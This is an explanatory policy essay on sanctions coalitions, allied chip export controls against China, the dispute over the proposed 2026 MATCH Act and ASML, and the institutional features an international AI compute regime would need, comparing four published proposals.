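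In the spring of 2012 the EU cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network most banks use for international payments. Turkey, which was outside the EU, paid for Iranian gas in lira, and Iranians used the lira to buy gold, which international sanctions did not then cover. Early's *Busted Sanctions* reports that Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. After bad publicity, much of the trade moved to Dubai, and Turkey's gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Couriers carried much of the gold in their hand luggage, under a rule that let each visitor bring in 50 kilograms.

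The EU could not discipline Turkey or the Emirates over this trade, because neither was a member. Both were military allies of the United States, which curbed the Turkish part of the trade only by threatening penalties of its own. A UN ban on selling gold to Iran would at least have covered both countries, and it might have influenced governments such as India's, which say they recognise only UN sanctions. An organization's approval may also protect a weak sender from retaliation, as Mertens found, even if it doesn't stop anybody from trading.

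An organization that binds its members can also keep them out of a coalition. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU told European companies not to comply with the renewed American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany set up Instex, a payment system meant to maintain trade with Iran, and by July 2019 seven more European countries had said they would join. Golub cites an expectation that Instex would have extremely limited practical effect, which proved correct. Many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the American market than in the Iranian one.

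## Allied chip export controls as a coalition without an institution

Many large European companies left Iran to keep their access to the American market. The United States has additional leverage over foreign makers of chipmaking machines, because those machines depend on American parts and software. But it does not make every machine itself. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms compete with them in several of those steps. The most advanced machines for *lithography*, which prints the circuit pattern with light, come from ASML, a Dutch company with no American competitor. The United States therefore needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep China from making advanced AI chips.

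### What the three governments agreed

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. It acted alone, then sought partners. In January 2023 American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding but published no text. From July, Japan required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. From September, the Netherlands required them for ASML's better immersion machines, which sharpen the pattern by shining deep ultraviolet light through water. ASML had never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China because the Dutch government had not licensed them.

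The coalition behind the chip export controls is ad hoc. No organization called for the controls or runs them, and each government applies its own law. Like COCOM, the coalition aims to hold back an adversary's technology, so China could not end the controls with any single concession. Drezner's scores for concessions are a poor guide to such a campaign, but his question about whether partners stay in the coalition applies directly.

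So far the coalition has grown tighter. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of two older immersion lithography models to advanced Chinese plants because the machines contained some American parts. The Netherlands began requiring its own export licenses for both models in September 2024. That December the United States extended its rules to many more foreign-made tools but exempted those shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own.

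### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement did not carry the controls

An organization for export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, already existed. It replaced COCOM in 1996, and its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and *dual-use* goods (civilian goods with military uses). Adding an item requires consensus among the members, including Russia. Since 2022, most of the other members have been trying to keep chips out of Russian weapons, so Russia has little reason to agree to additions.

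Even without Russia as a member, the Wassenaar Arrangement would have been poorly suited to the chip controls. Its founders agreed that it would not be directed against any state, and the chip controls target China. It could have provided at most a common list, because each member decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members cannot object to one another's exports, as COCOM members could, so the Netherlands could have sold China a listed machine without breaking any Wassenaar rule.

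In 2024 the United States and several allies began adding the same items, including quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, to their national export control lists without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. The United States waived some of its own licence requirements for countries that had adopted matching controls. These waivers reward governments for joining, but only the United States penalizes one that leaves.

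### A deadline for allies

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed writing the allied controls into American law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would require American officials to negotiate with allies first and to impose the controls on those allies if the talks failed.

Allies would have to stop selling certain chipmaking tools to China and a few other countries, and stop servicing machines at listed plants. The banned tools would include every immersion lithography machine, however old its design. Officials would add any other tool that no country of concern makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

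| Time after the Act becomes law | What American officials must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Open talks with allies that make the tools |
| 60 days | List the tools and the Chinese plants covered |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks and on incentives for allies |
| 150 days | Apply the controls to American tools, and either certify that all allies have matched them or name those that have not |
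| 240 days | Meet the same deadline, if they have used the one waiver the Act allows |

The United States would then claim jurisdiction over the tools themselves for any ally listed as not having matched the controls. The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule and related rules. The Act would cover foreign products made with American technology, products with any American content, and products containing chips presumably made with American tools. Almost any modern machine contains such a chip. Officials could also restrict what foreign companies do with the American components they buy. This may be simpler to enforce, since ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego.

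Under the Act, an ally that adopted the controls later could be released from the American ones. If American officials then determined that the ally had materially weakened its controls, they would have 60 days to reimpose their own. Ad hoc coalitions normally have no set penalty for backsliding. The Act would create one, and the United States, as the leading sender, would both decide when it applied and enforce it.

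A threat in a statute is also harder to drop than one made by a president. The administration could easily get around the aid laws of the early COCOM years, but the MATCH Act allows only one delay, of up to 90 days, and only if the ally is already taking verifiable steps. Officials would keep some discretion, however, because they could accept any allied policy with "the same practical effect" as the American controls, and an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could read that phrase generously.

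The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is a little gentler. It describes a diplomatic agreement, supported by positive incentives, as the best path to alignment. Before extending controls to an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine American security. Officials unwilling to certify this could argue that they lacked the authority to extend the controls, even if the ally had not complied.

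Both versions of the bill exempt plants in China that foreign companies already own and operate, which protects the South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with factories there. As a result, fewer governments have a reason to oppose it. The exemption also leaves ASML with some Chinese sales.

The sponsors' most likely route to passing the MATCH Act is the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. In late November the plan was to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill, but its terms were still being negotiated, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by Digitimes. The Act was still a proposal on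 4 December, when the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

### Gaps and leakage

The bill's sponsors argue in its text that adversaries are exploiting gaps in the present controls, and that aligning allied controls would give companies a level playing field. American rules have been stricter than Dutch and Japanese ones in several respects, notably on servicing machines at advanced Chinese plants. When an American company has to turn down an order, a Japanese competitor may be free to take it. If it does, China still gets the tool and the American company loses the sale, as the two-supplier model predicts.

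The Dutch government objects to the method as well as the cost. It has argued since June that a sovereign state decides its own export controls, and *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it considers the Act's reach unacceptable between partners. The possible losses for ASML alone are large. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) cites ASML's annual report, which shows that Chinese customers paid the company €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29 percent of its sales. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. That is close to ASML's entire annual sales to Chinese customers, so it is best read as an upper limit, especially since ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 percent in 2026.

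ASML also says that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmakers, and the Dutch parliament made a similar point to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, and Chinese companies have had a strong reason to build their own tools since at least 2022. But the U.S. House of Representatives version of the bill is weak on this point because it tests whether China can make a comparable tool on the day the Act becomes law. If a Chinese company caught up two years later, allied firms could still be giving up sales of a tool that China no longer needed from them. The Act would expire after five years, which limits the damage.

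Other European governments took the Dutch side at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden. Germany has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and Chen writes for a Chinese state newspaper, so both have reason to emphasize a dispute among Western allies. But they were relaying POLITICO, Reuters and Bloomberg, and The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) also reports that the ministers backed the Dutch.

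Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls work without leakage and that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely on an equal footing. The sponsors' complaint about gaps can also be true, because leakage means that goods reach China in breach of the rules, whereas a gap is a sale the rules permit. An immersion machine that ASML ships to China under a valid Dutch licence is a gap to the bill's sponsors and an ordinary export to the Commission. The two sides disagree mostly about how much to control, which Fearon would call a bargaining problem, and only a little about whether anyone is cheating.

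The Commission had already accepted some American influence over European technology rules. In August 2025, the EU promised to match American technology security requirements as part of a deal that capped American tariffs on European semiconductors at 15 percent, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). This was issue linkage of the kind Martin describes. American negotiators can cite the promise, though national governments still largely control export licences.

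### What the United States itself gives up

In Martin's theory, partners are more likely to join if the leading sender visibly bears costs. American chip toolmakers have lost sales in China since 2022, and the MATCH Act would cost them more sales by applying the same countrywide ban to American and allied tools. Partners could also be more confident that the United States would not quietly let its own toolmakers back into the market, because that would require changing the law.

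American policy on finished AI chips has been much less steady. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. The government reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. In December President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent. The Commerce Department changed its rules accordingly in January 2026. It had been refusing almost all licences for chips of that class, but would now consider applications case by case, with conditions including a limit on volume.

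| | What the United States gave up under the January 2026 rules | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Sales of the H200 under licence, with a 25 percent cut for the government |
| Chipmaking tools | Tools and servicing for China's advanced plants | Many tools for plants that make older types of chip |

Chips and lithography machines arguably warrant different treatment, because a chip wears out or becomes obsolete while a lithography machine can make chips for decades. Supporters of the H200 sales also argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. But partners could reasonably object that the United States earns money from its own exception while asking the Netherlands to give up more of ASML's sales. The Europeans had a similar grievance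 in 1982, when American farmers kept their Soviet customers during the pipeline dispute.

The MATCH Act would bar sales to Huawei and certain other companies, but each administration could still decide whether to allow AI chip sales to most Chinese buyers, such as internet companies. The United States has also bargained over its controls with China. In November 2025, during a truce in their tariff dispute, it suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Such bargaining may make partners doubt that the American controls will last, though nobody has measured this doubt among Dutch or Japanese officials.

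### Where the theory fits and where it does not

The Dutch and Japanese controls have lasted more than three years, and the Dutch have expanded theirs, even though, on Drezner's account, an ad hoc coalition should be prone to collapse.

The small number of suppliers may be one reason. In the two-supplier example, a supplier is tempted by the chance to take over its competitor's sales, but ASML had no American competitor. A Chinese plant that cannot get American etching tools may even buy fewer machines from ASML. Japanese companies do compete with American ones, so by this reasoning Japan should be the more tempted partner. Yet the loudest public opposition to the MATCH Act has come from the Netherlands, probably because the Act would directly hit its largest technology company.

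American leverage over suppliers is another explanation. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European companies could ship turbines they had already built, whereas ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts. Restricting those parts would also hurt the United States less than a trade war, since it could forbid their use in machines bound for China and still let ASML build machines for American plants. The case of the two older immersion models suggests that this works, because the Netherlands adopted the American restriction as its own within a year. But that step affected a narrow set of sales, and the MATCH Act's demands go much further. Heavy use of this leverage would also give foreign toolmakers a reason to design American parts out of their machines.

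The coalition may also have held simply because its partners have not yet had to give up much. China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's sales in 2022, before the Dutch controls, and 29 percent in 2025. Chinese chipmakers were buying whatever the rules still allowed, partly because they feared the rules would tighten. ASML would presumably have sold more without the controls, but the Dutch government was under little pressure to leave the coalition while its main exporter's dependence on China doubled. Most members of the European Community were in a similar position over Argentine beef in 1982. If so, the three years since 2023 are weak evidence against Drezner, and the coalition would face a real test only if the partners had to stop selling immersion machines to China altogether.

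The record looks more like a dilution of the controls than a collapse of the coalition. From the start, the partners' published rules covered fewer tools than the United States wanted. Fearon argues that long-lasting agreements are harder to negotiate, which also helps explain why the United States and its partners are still arguing over the controls, since few people expect chip controls on China to end soon.

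There is less evidence for Martin's view. An ally that doubted American resolve ought to complain about the H200 sales, but the European objections to the MATCH Act concern sovereignty and lost business. Ministers may doubt American resolve without saying so. They might also object just as strongly if Nvidia sold nothing to China, because ASML's losses would be the same.

The theory explains the EU's role least well. Martin and Drezner treat an institution's backing as something a leading sender wins for its campaign, but here the Netherlands has won the EU's support for resisting the United States. According to Chen, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said a joint European response would be important if the MATCH Act passed, and his French counterpart said all the EU's instruments remained available. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels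 weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations for a possible trade confrontation.

That support also creates audience costs. The Dutch government asked five governments and the Commission to stand with it, so it would lose face if it accepted the American terms a few months later. It has also taken a public position in front of the target, since the Dutch foreign minister said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage. The Dutch controls remain in force, so this is not backsliding. If Congress passes the Act, ASML may well stop the shipments whatever its government says, and the Netherlands would then have to decide whether to enforce an American rule it has publicly rejected.

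## The institutional backing an AI compute regime would need

An AI compute regime could take one of two forms. In a *supplier regime*, the states that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools withhold them from outsiders, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already do with China. In an *agreement among rivals*, the United States, China and other states would limit their own AI development, check on one another, and punish any state that broke the limits.

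A government defects from a supplier regime by licensing a sale. The sale brings its exporters profits and jobs, and the damage is usually gradual because the buyer needs years to build a chip plant. Firms can also smuggle chips, and a country outside the regime can become a place where companies use advanced chips without safeguards, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls a "compute haven".

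In an agreement among rivals, a violator gains a lead over states that have stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so a violator could benefit quickly. The paper argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every intellectual task, would threaten everyone, including the state that built it. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but a government that doubted it could think it had much to gain.

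Sanctions matter in an AI compute agreement mainly after a violation. The other members would then have to give up trade with the violator, and each would be tempted to leave that to the rest. If the violator were China or the United States, the other members would be giving up far more than the trade in chips. An agreement among rivals would also need a working supplier regime to deny chips to states that refused to join.

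### Six requirements and the evidence for them

Members need a shared control list so that nobody can claim a disputed sale was allowed. COCOM's history supports this and suggests keeping the list short, since members agreed to improve enforcement after they cut the list in 1954. The statistical support is thin. Bapat and Morgan found that coalitions with several demands did better when they worked through an institution, but they had few cases. An AI list would need frequent updates as chips improve, and each update would give a reluctant member another chance to hold out.

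*Reports on sales and diversion* have strong support in theory because countries gain less from cheating when others notice it sooner. The evidence from past sanctions is weaker, partly because Drezner's data don't record which organizations had inspectors. The need is fairly clear for chips. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot shipments through third countries and stop outsiders from renting the same computing power, but the controls don't provide any of these abilities.

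Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would have gaps at first, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chipmaking tools should be easier to track because they are large and their makers usually service them.

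The evidence for *compensation* comes from cases such as the payments to Turkey and Jordan during the Iraq embargo, and nobody can observe what those states would have done without the money. The sums needed for chips look manageable. If a wider ban halved ASML's Chinese sales, which were €9.52 billion in 2025, and a third of the lost revenue would have been profit, full compensation would cost about €1.6 billion a year. The harder problem is that a company paid for lost orders has a reason to exaggerate them. Payments based on past sales would be more difficult to inflate, and members could provide part of the compensation as orders from their own chip plants.

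The evidence on whether *visible costs for the leader* attract partners is mixed. Martin and King found that costlier sanctions had more participants, while Drezner found no clear link. A simpler argument for this requirement is that partners resent a leader that exempts its own exports, as the United States has done with some of Nvidia's chips.

Members also need *a voting rule that keeps violators from blocking decisions*. The UN disputes over North Korea and Iran show that voting rules can determine an outcome, but Russia and China's rejection of snapback shows that states may not obey a decision they opposed. The simplest rule would exclude the accused state from the vote. In a supplier club of five, for example, three of the other four could be enough to find a violation. But a powerful state may refuse to join a body that can outvote it.

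Finally, *penalties should continue unless members vote to end them*. The EU's freeze on Russia's central-bank assets now works this way. But governments that lose patience may comply less, as with the embargo on Iraq, so a penalty should come with stated conditions for lifting it. Fearon's reasoning implies that governments will also negotiate harder over a penalty they expect to last.

### Four proposals compared

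Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards. An international AI agency would set standards for safe and secure AI development, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. A country that fell short could not buy chips in those quantities until it complied, so the penalty would continue by default. It would also hurt the country's AI companies, which need each new generation of chips to stay competitive.

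But this penalty falls on importers, while in a supplier regime the exporters are the ones tempted to backslide. Belfield expects the main suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) to take part because they worry about China, value their ties with the United States and don't want other countries to undercut their own AI rules. These are good reasons to join, but they may not be enough to make a supplier refuse a large order several years later. His main account of the agreement includes neither a voting rule nor compensation for suppliers.

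The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. Members would update a register of their larger chip clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. The United States and China would both make visible sacrifices, since the draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

The agreement's weak point is its decision rule. The executive council governing it would at first have only the United States and China as members, and could act only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, and presumably a finding that it had broken the rules. Even against other states, the council could only call for sanctions, not order them.

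The draft avoids the veto by letting any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" on its own as a last resort, from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A violator cannot veto these actions, but it may doubt that anyone would bomb the data centres of a nuclear power. The council would review each action afterwards, but a council member that had misused this provision could block criticism of itself.

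The draft also gives suppliers little reason to join. Every sale of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the council's consensus, so China could stop ASML from equipping a plant in Japan. The Netherlands would have no vote at the start. The commentary mentions paying American owners for chips the government takes, but the draft has no compensation for toolmakers. It mainly offers the right to keep making and using chips under supervision.

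The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. This default favours whichever power wants looser limits.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, briefly describe multilateral export controls as one of many verification tools. Members would share a list of restricted countries, and selling AI chips or major components to those countries would in effect require a licence from an international authority. If the authority deadlocked, it would presumably issue no licence. Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement, but they acknowledge that such controls would be hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

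*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop dangerous training runs by restricting computing power. Chipmakers would report production and sales to a registry, and inspectors could make surprise audits. Penalties would include coordinated sanctions and loss of access to essential parts. The paper argues that voluntary measures will not be enough, but it models its export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which leaves each member free to license a sale.

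It also suggests that a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN could run these controls, but doesn't choose among them. The choice matters because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are not members of the G7. The OECD includes the Netherlands and South Korea but not Taiwan or China, and China has a veto in the UN Security Council.

| Requirement | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
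|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control list | Advanced chips and tools | Chips and tools, with details to follow | Chips and major components | Chips, tools and parts |
| Reports | Chip registry and audits | Registers, notice of transfers, inspections | Many methods | Registry and surprise audits |
| Compensation | None set out | For American chip owners only | Outside its scope | Cites American farm subsidies, names no payer |
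| Costs for the leader | Not addressed | Ban on large training runs | Not addressed | Limits on chip production |
| Rule no violator can block | No voting rule | Fails against the United States or China | Not addressed | Forum undecided |
| Lasting penalties | Yes, for importers | Partly | No sale without a licence | No duration given |

Technical studies do not fill these gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals, including three of these four, but set institutional structure aside. They conclude that controlling new chips is feasible because, in the worst case, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. That assumes the supplier states would agree to this. Only two of the eight proposals include export controls on chipmaking tools.

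### A large contract in year four

Suppose five supplier states have stopped selling a tool to a large country outside their group. In the fourth year of the ban, a buyer in that country offers a toolmaker in one of the five states a five-year contract worth $600 million a year in profit. The toolmaker's government counts this profit in full, but it thinks weakening the ban would do the equivalent of $300 million a year in harm to its security. If nobody responds, the government gains a net $300 million a year by allowing the sale.

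If the other four states then let their own companies sell, competition halves the toolmaker's profit and the harm to security rises to $500 million a year. Whether the sale is worthwhile depends on how soon they do so.

| When the others start selling | Profit over five years | Harm to security | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| After three years | $2.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
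| After two years | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 0 |
| After one year | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion | −$0.5 billion |

Under an ad hoc pact with no published list, the government could say that the tool differed slightly from the banned type. The other members might learn of the sale only from the company's accounts, then spend months arguing over whether it counted. If they took more than two years to respond, the sale would be worth making. They might not respond at all, because resuming their own sales would also hurt their security.

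The leading sender could threaten the government directly, for example by cutting off parts for the toolmaker. The government could then look for allies, as the Netherlands has over the MATCH Act. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article based partly on Reuters, reports that the Dutch trade minister plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask the United States not to enforce the Act if it passes. What happens to the contract would then depend on a dispute between allies.

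In a small supplier club, the government would have to tell the other members about the licence application before deciding, and a published list would show that the tool was covered. A common fund could pay half the lost profit, or $300 million a year, which would cancel the gain from selling. The other four members would each pay $75 million a year. Any embarrassment from breaking the club's rules would then make refusing the contract the better choice.

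The club has weaknesses too. If updates to the list need unanimity, the government could block the next one until it gets more money. And if the outsider learns to make a similar tool, the sale does less harm. If the harm fell from $300 million to $100 million a year, the government would gain $500 million a year by selling, and the fund would no longer be enough to prevent the sale. The other members could increase the payment, but taking the tool off the list might make more sense.

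A UN mandate would cover every possible seller, and the government could tell its toolmaker that the mandate left the government no choice. That might work if no permanent member of the Security Council backed the outsider, although Early and Spice found no evidence that UN sanctions stop member states from increasing their trade with a target. If the outsider were China, it would veto the mandate.

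A UN-style body would also have to find a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Their own draft would treat the contract differently, because it presumes that sales to non-members will be refused. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Leaving would cost a supplier far more than any contract is worth, so a country with a large chip industry might never join.

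### Where the comparison with past sanctions is weak

When suppliers all sell the same good, as the grain exporters did in 1980, one defector can undo an embargo. Chip suppliers often control different steps of the same process, which makes an embargo harder to break. Suppose each of five suppliers independently has a 90 percent chance of staying in. If they all sell the same good, the embargo needs all five to stay, and the chance of that is only 59 percent. If the target needs each of them for a different step, one remaining supplier can keep the embargo working, and there is almost no chance that all five leave.

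The real supply chain falls between these extremes. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, but three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and American and Japanese toolmakers compete with each other. A supplier club should therefore worry most about the steps where several countries sell similar products.

China is also a much larger target than most countries in the sanctions datasets, so it can pay more for restricted goods and do more harm when it retaliates. If Mertens is right that an organization's backing protects weaker senders from retaliation, small suppliers such as the Netherlands have a stronger reason to want that backing.

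High stakes could make an institution less necessary. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce the rules against others. This is plausible for governments that share the worry, but governments that don't are more likely to defect. Barnett also thinks the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement, though he warns this would be harder in a world with more independent powers. The dispute over ASML suggests that the United States already can't take its allies' agreement for granted.

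Better algorithms could weaken both kinds of regime. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Scher and colleagues would exempt from monitoring any cluster equivalent to 16 or fewer H100s, a data-centre chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. If a model takes 10,000 such chips to train today, developers could train an equally capable one in the same time on 16 after about six years at the slow rate, or about a year and a half at the fast one.

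This is a bigger problem for an agreement among rivals, which has to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms as well as chips. A supplier regime aims to keep its members ahead, and they benefit from better algorithms too, so it could still work for a while after outsiders reach today's level.

Chinese chipmaking threatens a supplier regime more directly. In the earlier two-supplier example, each state valued a full embargo at 1,500 and would stay in it only if it weighted next year's payoff at 0.58 or more. If China's own production cut the embargo's value to 1,200 and nothing else changed, the required weight would rise to 0.79. If the value fell to 900, the embargo would be worth no more than open trade, and neither state would stay. In September 2024, Belfield thought China was years if not decades from replacing foreign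 suppliers, but its chip industry has advanced since then.

The two kinds of regime may also conflict. Barnett wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries so that they can still monitor it if they later agree to restrain AI. Export controls help by keeping the best tools out of other countries, but they also give China more reason to build a separate supply chain. If China succeeds, an agreement among rivals will need inspectors in Chinese plants from the start.

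### The case for staying informal

Scher and Thiergart suggest that international cooperation may not be necessary in the short term. If strong export controls and very good security against theft preserved the American lead, the United States could regulate the most advanced AI at home without fearing that others would build it. An informal arrangement also avoids giving members a veto and can start without years of negotiation. COCOM shows that such an arrangement can last for decades.

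The argument is reasonable for now, but it assumes strong export controls, which the United States can't impose alone. The chip coalition also hasn't yet had to refuse the kind of contract described above. COCOM was informal only in the legal sense. It had agreed lists, regular meetings and reviews of members' sales, and the chip coalition has nothing like them.

The three governments could adopt much of this without a treaty. They could publish a common list and tell one another about licence applications, and neither step would take much effort. Compensation would take more organization, because somebody has to collect the money and decide who has lost sales. Judging from past coalitions, a committee that did this work would probably be enough for a supplier regime as long as the number of suppliers stays small.

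An agreement among rivals would need much more, since the United States and China would not take each other's word. Cold War arms control offers some precedent, as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The technology for checking AI chips is less ready. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for verifying a treaty, such as meters built into chips, is the least developed. He cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to the data centres, but under the draft agreement either power could block a surprise inspection of its own sites.
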